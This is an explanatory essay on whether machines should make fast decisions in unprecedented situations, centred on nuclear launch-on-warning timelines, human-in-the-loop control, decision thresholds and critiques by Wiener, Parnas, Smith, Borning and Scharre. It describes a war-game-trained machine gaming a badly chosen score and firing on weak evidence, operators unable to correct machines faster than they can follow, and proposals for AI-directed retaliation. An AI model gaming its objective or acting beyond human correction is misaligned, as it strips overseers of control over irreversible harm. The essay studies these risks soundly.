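# Machine decision-making under time pressure in unprecedented situations

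## What it means to decide in minutes without precedent

People have argued since the early computer age over whether machines should make decisions that are needed within minutes in situations nobody has faced before. A nuclear attack is the standard case. The United States and Russia keep missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning, yet no leader, officer or computer has ever had to respond to a warning of a real attack. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that nobody could rely on a machine that had no nuclear wars to learn from. Other writers would give machines part of the work because people are too slow for it, while others want people to stay in command and have more time. How far each view is right depends on the decision, and a single missile alert involves several.

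### From warning to order

An attack on the United States by land-based missiles fired from Russia serves as the example here because the American procedure is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) sets out the steps that would follow. Blair, a former missile launch officer working outside government, estimated how many minutes they would take in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

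Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines about a minute after launch. Ground stations process the data and send them to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Omaha, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Blair estimates that the early-warning teams must report by minute four how confident they are that missiles threaten North America. If they report medium or high confidence, officers bring the president and whichever advisers they can reach into an emergency conference at some point between minutes four and nine. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, then takes about a minute to describe the threat and the possible responses.

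From about minute ten, ground radars in places such as Greenland, Alaska and Britain detect the missiles in mid-flight. They work on a different physical principle from the satellites' infrared sensors, so whatever causes a false alarm in the satellites is unlikely to cause one in the radars too. Knight-Boyle notes that the president might still order a launch before the radar data arrive.

In Blair's timeline, the president has until about minute 17 to deliberate. The president can pick a plan from a book of prepared strikes, ask for a new one (planners would have time to build a small strike but not a large one) or do nothing until the warheads land. Once the talk turns to strike options, the officer in charge at the Pentagon center opens a formal nuclear decision conference to select, pass on and authenticate an order. Nobody in it can overrule the president. The president proves their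 identity with a code, the Pentagon transmits the order by about minute 20, and the missile crews check it and unlock their weapons. The land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and no one can recall or disarm them afterward. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

The last American missile leaves its silo at about the moment the first Russian warhead arrives, leaving no spare time. The decision window, the time between the first warning and the last moment a choice can still take effect, runs from minute one to roughly minute seventeen. Assessment and briefing take more than half of it.

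The steps for warning the president of a missile attack are public. *Countdown to Doomsday*, a National Park Service article about an old Minuteman missile site, describes the satellites, the coastal radars and NORAD's report to the president. The flight times are not in dispute either, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, gives about thirty minutes for a missile from Russian territory. Estimates of how long the president would have to think vary more. The same service attributes its figure of less than ten minutes to "some analysts", Blair's schedule works out at about seven, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three at best. These estimates differ because they depend on guesses about how long assessment takes and how late a launch order can go out, so it would be unwise to treat any of them as accurate to the minute.

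Missiles launched from submarines leave less time to decide. The Congressional Research Service puts their flight time at about half that of a missile from Russia. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, estimated that one fired from just off the coast could arrive within ten minutes, when, on Blair's timeline, the president would have only just heard the briefing. Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, expected such missiles to threaten command aircraft on their runways first, and the more accurate missiles that could destroy silos to follow ten to twenty minutes later. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably reach their targets without triggering any warning.

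The timetable is based on launch under attack, the practice of firing after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. US presidents have this option but don't have to use it. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in other kinds of nuclear crisis.

### Little time and no precedent

A missile alert is hard because there is little time to decide and no precedent to rely on, and each of these difficulties can occur without the other. An airbag controller has a few hundredths of a second to decide whether a car has crashed. No person could take part in that decision, and few people mind, because engineers have crashed many cars to learn how sensor readings from a collision differ from those from a pothole. In a new pandemic, health officials may face a virus that spreads and kills unlike any they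 have dealt with, so earlier outbreaks are a doubtful guide, but they have weeks to count cases, try a measure and drop it if it fails.

A learning history is a stock of past cases with known outcomes from which a person or machine has learned to decide. The airbag controller has one, and when that history is good, deciding quickly is an engineering problem. The health officials lack a close learning history and build one as they go, which takes time. A president under missile warning has neither a learning history nor the time to build one. Carter wrote that "since no one has ever been in a nuclear war," leaders would have to fall back largely on preconceived notions. The two bombs of 1945 are little help, since the United States dropped them on a country that had no nuclear weapons and no means of retaliating.

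Every situation is new in some respect, so "unprecedented" here describes a situation that differs, in ways that matter to the decision, from every case the decider has learned from or been tested on. Engineers use a broader term, distribution shift, for any difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use. Some shifts are harmless. For example, software that has learned to recognize missiles from test launches, most of them single shots from familiar sites, would probably cope with a test on a colder morning. But two hundred launches at once, from mobile launchers, with decoys and jamming, in the second week of a war, would differ from those tests in nearly every feature the software had learned to use.

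Messmer (2025) lists the gap between peacetime and crisis data among the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*. She argues that few nuclear crises have occurred, and that a system trained on other kinds of crises would be more likely to miss or misread signals. People have the same trouble. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he used to run exercises on scenarios absent from his planning guidance because the September 11 attacks had shown him how comfortable planners become with the events they expect.

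Some steps in the sequence have more precedent than others, though. Rockets go up often, and each launch leaves a heat signature on record. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how a system could compare a suspected launch with launches of known missiles. But recorded heat signatures don't help determine whether a launch is an attack, because that depends on what the other government wants and fears that week.

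### Four tasks for a machine

A government might give a machine at least four jobs between the first heat signature and the launch order, and much of the argument is confused because writers have different jobs in mind.

*Raising a warning* means judging that sensor data may indicate an attack and alerting someone. Machines already do part of this. According to Agahi, US early-warning systems detect and track launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the data and assess the threat. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

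*Advising*, or decision support, means sorting evidence or recommending an action and leaving the choice to a person. A program would be advising if it merged satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one estimate for the emergency conference, or if it ranked the strike plans.

Intercepting missiles is a defensive use of force, directed at an object in flight. It requires heavy computation in very little time. Knight-Boyle describes a floating radar in the Pacific that has to tell an incoming warhead from the countermeasures around it and send the result to interceptors while the warhead and interceptors are moving.

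*Launching a retaliation* is the task that most people picture. The nearest historical example is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not contact the leadership, pass launch authority to the lower-ranking officer operating it. Even then, a person would decide whether to launch.

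Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that he knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control. This term covers the people, procedures and equipment through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. A year later, his assessment looks roughly right for the United States. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. AI-run retaliation is therefore hypothetical, but AI for warning and advice is currently being procured.

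### Where the person stands

Each task also requires a choice about the person's role. A machine with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The terms come from policy on conventional weapons, where their meaning is slightly narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an in-the-loop weapon, which engages only targets "selected by a human operator". On-the-loop operators can watch an engagement and halt it, according to the *Defense Primer* (2024). A weapon that needs neither kind of human involvement is fully autonomous. The *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not forbid such weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

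If the person does nothing, a machine with a person in the loop holds fire, while a machine with a person on the loop fires. In the second arrangement, every minute cut from the decision window therefore reduces the person's control. Conventional targeting may be moving toward that arrangement. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the US military foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

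Pre-delegation is older than either. Someone with authority grants it in advance to a subordinate or a machine, for stated conditions. In 1956, when the United States had almost no early warning and poor means of sending orders, President Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he allowed certain commanders to respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Knight-Boyle follows the practice through later administrations, which cut it back until the last known formal authority lapsed in 1992. Kehler explained to her that the risks had come to outweigh the benefits.

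Pre-delegation addresses the shortage of time by making the decision years earlier, when there is time to deliberate. But whoever writes the conditions must foresee the situation, which is difficult when it has no precedent. For example, US standing orders in force until 1968 called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, apparently regardless of which of the two had attacked. President Johnson changed the orders after his advisers told him to. A program that launches on stated conditions is also a form of pre-delegation, but it lacks an officer's ability to notice that the orders do not fit the situation.

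### How sure is sure enough

Anyone who must decide whether to act on a warning of an attack can err by acting on a false alarm, when no attack is happening, or by failing to act on a real attack, which is called a miss. How sure the decider should be before acting can be calculated from how bad each error would be.

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let L_false be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and L_miss the loss from not acting on a real attack, each measured against what the right choice would have brought. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L_miss. Acting is the better choice when

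(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss

and, after p × L_false is added to both sides and the terms are rearranged, when

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the units do not matter. The numbers below are invented to show how far the threshold moves.

| Task and assumption | L_false | L_miss | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception; a false alarm wastes one interceptor | 1 | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
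| Interception; the target may be a friendly aircraft | 500 | 1,000 | about 33% |
| Retaliation; most forces survive if the president waits | 1,000 | 10 | about 99% |
| Retaliation; waiting destroys the ability to respond | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

In the first row, an interceptor should fire at almost anything that might be a warhead. A machine that is wrong 99 times in 100 would still be worth having if it is fast and does not run out of interceptors. The second row shows that mistaken interceptions can do serious harm. US Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, and Messmer notes that human operators were in the loop.

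Retaliation needs more care because L_miss is easy to get wrong. Firing back does not stop the warheads already on their way, and the people under them die in either case. L_miss is therefore only what a president loses by retaliating later instead of now, which may be small. The Navy keeps most deployed US nuclear weapons on submarines at sea, which such an attack could not reach, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*. Carter observed in 1985 that the submarine force could do its job without fast warning. The third row has 99% because L_false, a nuclear war begun by mistake, is so much larger than L_miss. A planner who fears that the opening strike would kill the leadership and cut communications will put L_miss far higher and arrive at something like the fourth row. Some defenders of prompt launch argue that having the option deters an attack, a benefit that a rule for the moment of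 decision leaves out.

The other two tasks, warning and advising, fit the same scheme. A false warning that goes no further than the duty officers does little harm, so a warning system can have a low threshold, as long as the people who receive its alerts check them before acting. Shanahan worries that under stress and time pressure they will not, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An advisory system needs no threshold, because it can report p and leave the president, who is accountable for the losses, to weigh them.

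The rule also leaves out the option to wait and learn more, which is available for part of the window. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that a satellite system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it will sound about 101 times, once for a real attack, so the probability that any given alarm is real is about 1%. That is high enough to justify firing an interceptor but far too low to justify retaliation. If radars with the same error rate and unrelated faults then confirm the alarm, the probability rises to about 91%, which is above the 50% threshold but still below the 99% one.

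The false-alarm rate is the only number in that example that could come from experience, since operators can run the system through years of peace and count its errors. Nobody has a record of how often attacks come, or of how well the sensors would work against an enemy trying to blind them. If a bad week raises the chance of attack to one day in 1,000, the chance that the same satellite alarm signals a real attack is about 50% instead of 1%. The judgment that it is a bad week has to come from outside the sensor data.

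## The case that machines cannot be relied on without experience

The oldest objection to giving machines a part in nuclear decisions is that they have no nuclear wars to learn from. Norbert Wiener raised it in 1960 about learning machines. In the 1980s computer scientists raised related objections to ordinary software for early warning and missile defense, and critics of current AI have returned to the subject. These writers don't all mean the same thing by a lack of experience, and some of their reasons are more convincing today than others.

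### Wiener and the checkers program

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from a program that played checkers. It scored each legal move on features such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement, and played the move with the highest score. It also reviewed finished games and adjusted the weight of each feature to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written it. Wiener thought this disproved the common belief that nothing could come out of a machine that its maker had not put in, and that machines would therefore stay under control. Samuel later disputed Wiener's conclusions.

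A program of this kind needs a stock of finished games and a rule for deciding who won. The games also have to be recent enough to be useful, since chess players learn less from old games as the theory of play changes. Even with a good record, the checkers program was clumsy in the endgame because it used one strategy throughout. That strategy suited a full board but not a nearly empty one, where a player has to maneuver into position before attacking.

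Wiener thought it quite likely that someone would use a learning machine to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Real wars could not train it, because enough of them "would probably see humanity already wiped out." Weapons would also change so much in the meantime that the early wars would be a poor guide to later ones. The machine would have to learn from war games instead, as officers already did, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, Wiener expected the machine to find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

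The rule for weighing false alarms against misses shows how this could happen. Suppose a war game awards many points for destroying enemy missiles in their silos and deducts few for starting a war by mistake. A machine trained on that game would treat L_false as small and L_miss as large, so its threshold for acting would be low. It would learn to fire on weak evidence, and it would score very well in the game.

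People might not catch the mistake in time. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because their nerves do not signal their body's position. Someone with a working off switch has a similar problem if the machine acts on its data faster than a person can follow. Wiener also gave a slower example, in which the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt with unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

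A badly chosen score is a different problem from a shortage of wars, since a machine with a thousand real wars to learn from would still go wrong if its makers scored them badly. But the problems are connected, because people usually discover that they have asked for the wrong thing by seeing results they dislike.

### No experts in atomic war

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, Norbert Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A learning machine would follow its instructions just as literally. If its makers told it to win a war game, it would do so even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless they had included survival in the definition of victory. People normally avoid such results by checking progress against their intermediate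 goals and turning back when something looks wrong, but they cannot do this if they are unable to inspect the machine's work until it has finished.

The book adds an argument about who writes the war games. Armies had always played outdated games, but when wars were frequent they also had veterans who knew what fighting was like. Nobody had been through a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so the hunger, disease and collapse that would follow were "known only by conjecture." Wiener also expected these guesses to be too low, so a game built on them would understate the damage. People who predicted the least damage could pass for patriots, and generals and missile companies had careers and markets to lose if such a war made no sense. He gave no evidence for this claim about motives, but if he was right, playing the game more often would not make the errors cancel out.

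The absence of experts in nuclear war also ruled out the expert supervision Wiener recommended for other machines. He wanted translation programs to work under an expert linguist, who would correct them as a teacher corrects pupils until they needed less help, and he wanted doctors to play a similar role in machine diagnosis. He then reminded readers that "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts." A general who corrected a machine's proposed launches would be replacing its guess with his own. As defenders of machines have pointed out, this lack of expertise counts against human commanders as well.

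He gave failsafe devices limited credit. An engineer who knows that a pump may break can design it to empty itself instead of exploding, but the engineer has to know about the danger in advance.

Wiener knew less about what governments were doing. He wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or the Soviet Union was toying with using learning machines to choose when to launch, which is a weak reason to believe it. His argument is better read as a warning about what would follow if either country used them this way.

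### Software that has to work the first time

The next dispute was over a machine that would shoot down missiles. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, to look for a way. The plan was for a network of sensors, weapons and computers that would destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Acting on weak evidence is easiest to justify when the task is interception, so one might expect the case against machines to be weakest here.

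In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas concluded that nobody would ever be able to trust the software for the missile-defense program. He had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft and had no objection to weapons work. Before resigning, he was one of nine scientists advising the program on computing for battle management. The position paid $1,000 a day, according to Mohr's *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (*New York Times*, 1985).

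Parnas first explained why software depends so heavily on trial and error. Engineers can describe most older kinds of machinery with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. If a bridge holds a 10-ton truck and a 20-ton truck, it will hold a 15-ton one. A large program offers no such guarantee, because it has a vast number of separate states and one changed value can send it down a path that nobody has run. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that the program will handle similar cases. In practice, programmers test and repair a program until managers accept the rate of new errors, then keep repairing it in use. Parnas's examples included programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

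A missile defense could not become reliable in this way, for several reasons.

- **The attack is unknown.** Programmers have to assume something about enemy missiles in order to write the routines that recognize them and filter out noise. The enemy can change those features on the day of battle and add decoys that nobody has seen. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result.
- **The system's own condition is unknown.** An attacker would jam channels and destroy sensors, so no one could say beforehand which parts would still be working. Parnas had seen software cope with failures only where engineers could predict them from past history, where they were rare and independent of each other, where the system had capacity to spare, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions held.
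- **Nobody can run a realistic test.** Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flight tests that come close to battle conditions, and errors still appear in combat. For missile defense the first realistic test would be the war.
- **Nobody can repair it in battle.** The fighting would be over before a programmer could find a fault, and people would have little chance to intervene at all.

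Parnas argued that better programming methods would not solve this, because they rely on experience too. Designers draw on similar programs they have built to divide a new one into parts, and without that experience they overlook difficult decisions. So the builders of a missile defense, like the machine and its operators, would lack a learning history. Parnas made the same complaint about the AI of the time, much of which consisted of rules that programmers obtained by questioning experts. He asked whether anybody could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys; if not, the programmers had no expert to question.

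Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published that December, also warned that reliable software for missile defense might be impossible. The Eastport Study Group, which advised the Pentagon, agreed that software was the program's main difficulty but thought a decentralized design would make it manageable. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research at Stanford, rejected the objection altogether. In a draft called *Computing for SDI* (1985), he denied that any law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs, and in a letter (1985) he argued that simulated battles can be more stressful than a real attack.

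Parnas's conclusion is also limited to Reagan's goal, which required extremely high confidence that the software would work when needed. A country that kept its deterrent and only wanted to stop some of the incoming warheads could accept much lower confidence. An unreliable interceptor may be worth having if nobody's plans depend on it.

### What a proof leaves out

When testing is impossible, researchers can still try to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. This approach, called program verification, was being developed in the 1980s. In *The Limits of Correctness*, presented at a symposium on accidental nuclear war, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued that people could not sleep more easily even if every program in an automatic launch-on-warning system had such a proof.

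Smith starts with how people build programs. A designer first makes a model of the problem, and every model leaves things out. A program that calculates drug doses may take account of a patient's weight and ignore their taste in music. Leaving things out makes the calculation possible, but the program acts on the whole patient, including whatever the designer omitted. Smith also described traffic lights that detected vehicles by their metal and allowed a set time for crossing. Bicycles had too little metal to trigger them, and he once saw the lights change when a tractor was only halfway across.

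A proof connects the program only to the model, and Smith wrote that no theory existed of how the model connects to the world. Even if someone proved that the traffic-light program follows its timing rules, the tractor would still be stuck in the intersection. Smith opened the paper with a warning radar in Greenland that in 1960 reported the rising moon as a missile attack. A proof would not have helped, because nobody had thought to include the moon in the specification.

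People have the same trouble with their own mental models, and they correct them by acting and seeing the results. Smith listed what this takes: adequate senses, the ability to judge what they report and to revise one's ideas, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures." A robot that misses a wheel on a conveyor belt has that luxury because it can try again, but a government that launches missiles on a false alarm does not. Smith's last condition may be the best short explanation of why even careful reasoning in advance is a poor substitute for experience in this case.

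Smith also asked whose intention a correct program is supposed to carry out. In his example, the public wants peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defense, and the defense department takes a strong defense to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician writes code to detect the difference between two volts and four. Everyone can follow their instructions faithfully and the result can still be something the public never wanted, as in Wiener's badly scored war game.

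A further difficulty is that designers who want a proof have a reason to leave out human operators, since nobody can prove much about how people behave. Yet when the moon triggered a false warning of attack, it was people who noticed that an attack made no sense.

Programmers can now verify larger programs than they could in 1985, but Smith's point does not depend on their size. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson repeated it decades later, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models."

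### Peacetime tests and wartime use

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Alan Borning (1987) applied these ideas to the whole system of nuclear warning and command. He argued that there was considerable doubt about whether anyone could make its computers reliable enough, and that they had to meet a higher standard than any other computer system because of what a failure could cause. He did not claim to prove that the computers would fail, but on this view the people who want to rely on them have to show that they work.

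Borning agreed that daily use exposes many faults, such as a radar that reacts to the moon. But nuclear command systems also have to work during a crisis, and as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never been on high alert at the same time. The Missile Attack Conference, the stage at which officers would bring in the president, had never taken place. Gaining experience of such conditions would require going through many dangerous crises. Simulations could find some faults, but designers simulate the circumstances they expect, and Borning thought the unexpected ones cause the worst failures.

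He was also suspicious of very low failure rates calculated for backup systems. In 1975 a fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems meant to back each other up. A similar doubt applies to the earlier two-sensor example, in which radars confirmed a satellite alarm and raised the probability of a real attack to about 91%. That figure assumed that the sensors' faults were unrelated. Suppose one satellite false alarm in ten has a cause that also fools the radars. Over 100,000 days, the radars would confirm about ten false alarms and one real attack, so a confirmed alarm would have only about a 9% chance of being real. Peacetime records might reveal a shared cause that occurs regularly, but not one that appears only in a crisis.

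Borning examined a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that the United States, if its submarines ever became vulnerable, could prepare to launch about 50 missiles as soon as satellites detected a massive attack. The response would be fixed in advance, and the leadership would only have to confirm that the attack was under way. Garwin calculated the risk that random noise would imitate the launch code. He found that even with a thousand stray signals a minute, accidental firings would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it very misleading because it ignored everything else that could go wrong. For example, the plan dropped the radar check. And although Garwin wanted the missiles to fly unarmed until they received a further command, the Soviet Union would see 50 of them coming and might fire back.

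Some officials hoped to reduce the danger by keeping automatic systems off in normal times. The director of the Strategic Defense Initiative suggested to Congress that important parts of the system go under automatic control only in a crisis. Borning thought a crisis was the worst possible time for an accidental activation. The plan would also hand control to the machine just when conditions no longer resembled those in which it had built its record.

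Borning extended the criticism to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a $600 million, five-year program that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed in 1983. It was meant to produce a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system that would track incoming reports, suggest actions and send orders. Borning wrote that if such a system ran on rules, it would probably give useful answers only in situations that the people who wrote its rules had anticipated. For a fuller critique, he referred readers to an assessment from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility by Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman. DARPA's director had replied to that assessment.

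### Data, tests and time to correct

Arguments from this period often combine three claims, that a machine has no data to learn from, that nobody can test it, and that nobody has time to correct it. Each can be true without the others. Nobody can correct an airbag controller in time, but its designers have both data and test results. NASA could not rehearse a landing on Mars before its two Viking probes arrived in 1976, and radio signals took too long for anyone on Earth to intervene. Both probes landed safely. Engineers had been able to test the parts separately, against physical laws that would not change during the landing. A missile defense is different because an opponent can choose conditions that the designers did not test.

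If data means the outcomes of real nuclear exchanges, the claim about data still holds, because no advance in computing can supply them. But machines can now do more without them. Samuel's program learned only from checkers games, and the rule-based systems that Parnas criticized contained only what an expert could put into words. Current systems learn from huge collections of material on a wide range of subjects. Wiener and Parnas could not have known how much of that learning would carry over to a nuclear crisis. Parnas's question about warheads and decoys is also a weaker objection now, because a program can learn from recorded flights to tell the two apart without an expert to imitate. It would still have difficulty with a decoy unlike those in the recordings.

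The claim about testing is only partly out of date. In 1985 proofs covered programs of a few hundred lines, while missile defense would have needed about ten million, a gap that partly reflected the technology of the time. Faster computers can also run far more simulated attacks. But people still set the conditions of a simulation according to how they imagine an attack, and more computing power mostly produces variations on what they imagined. Showing that the remaining failures are rare would also take an impractical number of successful tests.

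The shortage of time has eased the least. Programmers no longer need a helicopter to deliver a repair, but somebody still has to notice the fault and understand it first. On Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes for the entire decision. Missiles fly at least as fast as they did in 1985, and by Wiener's reasoning faster machines make the problem worse because they leave people further behind. Part of the shortage comes from policy, however. Borning traced the pressure to launch on warning to the doctrine that missiles in fixed silos are essential, and a government could give up that doctrine.

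This matters more for some tasks than for others. All three claims apply to a machine that launches a retaliation, and its action cannot be undone. The problem is less serious for warning software, because operators can at least count its false alarms in peacetime and fix the faults they find.

### The argument applied to current AI

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports that Paul Scharre defended a version of this position in a January 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on policy for autonomous weapons. His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted AI to speed up the analysis of a suspected attack to give the president more time. Neither proposed letting a machine decide whether to launch.

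Scharre asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" He compared the problem with self-driving cars, which have abundant data from real roads. They drive well in some settings and then, without warning, hit a concrete barrier or a parked fire truck. If a system with that much experience still fails in unusual situations, he reasoned, one with no experience of nuclear war should do worse. He would expect AI "to fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis.

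The older arguments from Wiener and Parnas concerned machines with no relevant record, but Scharre was also worried about machines with a good one. An early-warning system might make accurate predictions throughout years of peace and then go wrong in a crisis unlike anything in its data. By then its operators would have learned to trust it and stopped checking, which would make the failure harder to catch. Shanahan is also concerned about this automation bias.

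The car example supports part of this argument, since it shows that a large amount of data does not guarantee good behavior in rare cases and that a system can fail without warning. It does not show that people would do better, because people also crash cars. Scharre replied that society may accept some rate of road accidents, whereas nuclear command requires "zero tolerance for failures." Human officers cannot meet that standard either, so on its own it does not settle whether people or machines should do the job.

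Scharre's question is a weaker objection to some of the work Mineiro had in mind, such as calculating a missile's flight path, than to judging whether a launch is an attack, because only flight-path calculation has recorded cases to learn from. Scharre also asserted that people can respond flexibly to new conditions and that AI can't. That claim was about the systems of early 2025 and is the most likely of his claims to go out of date, but a newer model will still have no nuclear wars to learn from.

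Alvin Chew and Asha Hemrajani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, applied the argument to language models in *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025). They wrote that the models would be less effective in nuclear command because history offers no cases from which they could learn about the aftermath of nuclear launches. This is too simple, because language models train on text that includes histories of past crises, strategic theory, studies of Hiroshima and many novels about nuclear war. But none of that text records how a nuclear exchange between two armed states turned out. A model trained on it learns what people suppose would happen, which is the conjecture that Wiener complained about in 1964.

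Chew and Hemrajani would prefer governments to keep language models out of these decisions until researchers know more. If a government uses one anyway, they want the model's developers to bias it toward de-escalation. The developers would then face Wiener's scoring problem, since they would have to decide in advance how strong the bias should be, with no wars to check it against.

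## The case for letting machines decide

Few people who would let machines make some of these decisions claim that machines have the experience Wiener said they lacked. Some argue that certain attacks leave no time for a person to decide, and others that people have no experience of nuclear war either. Engineers have replied that they can test a large system piece by piece, and that a machine only carries out what its programmers put into it. A last argument, from deterrence theory, is that an enemy may take a threat more seriously if nobody can call it off.

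### Attacks that leave no time for a person

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the research program that Borning later criticized, gives an early official version of the argument about time. DARPA thought that a defense against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it was likely that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems." No such defense existed, and missile defense was not one of the three applications that the program set out to build. DARPA also conceded that the factors affecting such decisions would be very complex and unpredictable, which was largely why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software.

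DARPA gave a recent example of a surprise defeating a computer. In a conflict it did not name, one side used a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any maneuver. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost them all. The fix was simple, but nobody in the field could program it. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and fly it out, which took several days.

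DARPA concluded that with the computers of 1983, commanders would often have to rely on people alone when something unpredictable happened, so it wanted to build machines that could adapt. It was most impressed by recent advances in expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from human specialists, because people can inspect their reasoning and change their rules quickly. Quick rule changes would have helped the radar crews, who had days to respond, but nobody has time to write a new rule during a missile attack, so the machine needs to have the right one already.

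The argument about time shows that a person cannot do a job fast enough, but not that a machine can do it well. The argument also depends on the job having to be done that fast. Interception does have to be fast, because a late interceptor is useless, and the threshold for firing is usually low enough that even a mediocre machine is worth having. It is much less obvious that retaliation has to be fast.

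Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need a machine to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. The change from bombers to missiles had already cut the warning from hours to minutes, and newer weapons could cut it further. They quoted a RAND Corporation engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low, by indirect routes, and could destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. A president might then be unable to detect the attack, choose a response and send the order in time, and an enemy who knew this might be more willing to strike.

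Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. An AI system would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described this as giving AI control over the launch button, which is fair, although the president would have approved the options. This is pre-delegation to a machine, and it depends on the machine correctly identifying the kind of attack under way. If it were wrong, it could carry out a response the president had approved for a different kind of attack.

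Lowther and McGiffin compared their idea with three alternatives and saw drawbacks in each. The United States could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways so that more of them survived, and respond only after a first strike, but many Americans and perhaps the country's leaders would die in that strike. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to, which they considered contrary to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate, but if one nuclear power refused to negotiate, countries would race for the ability to strike first.

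Lowther and McGiffin were less sure of the automated system than their title suggests. They called AI "no panacea" and wrote that their primary concern was not which option the country chose. They also accepted the fact on which Wiener had based his case. A program can master Go by playing it repeatedly, they wrote, but "in nuclear conflict there is no iterative learning process." They therefore expected a learning system to be harder to design than a narrow one that picks whichever planned option best fits its programmers' criteria. Even the narrow system might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree".

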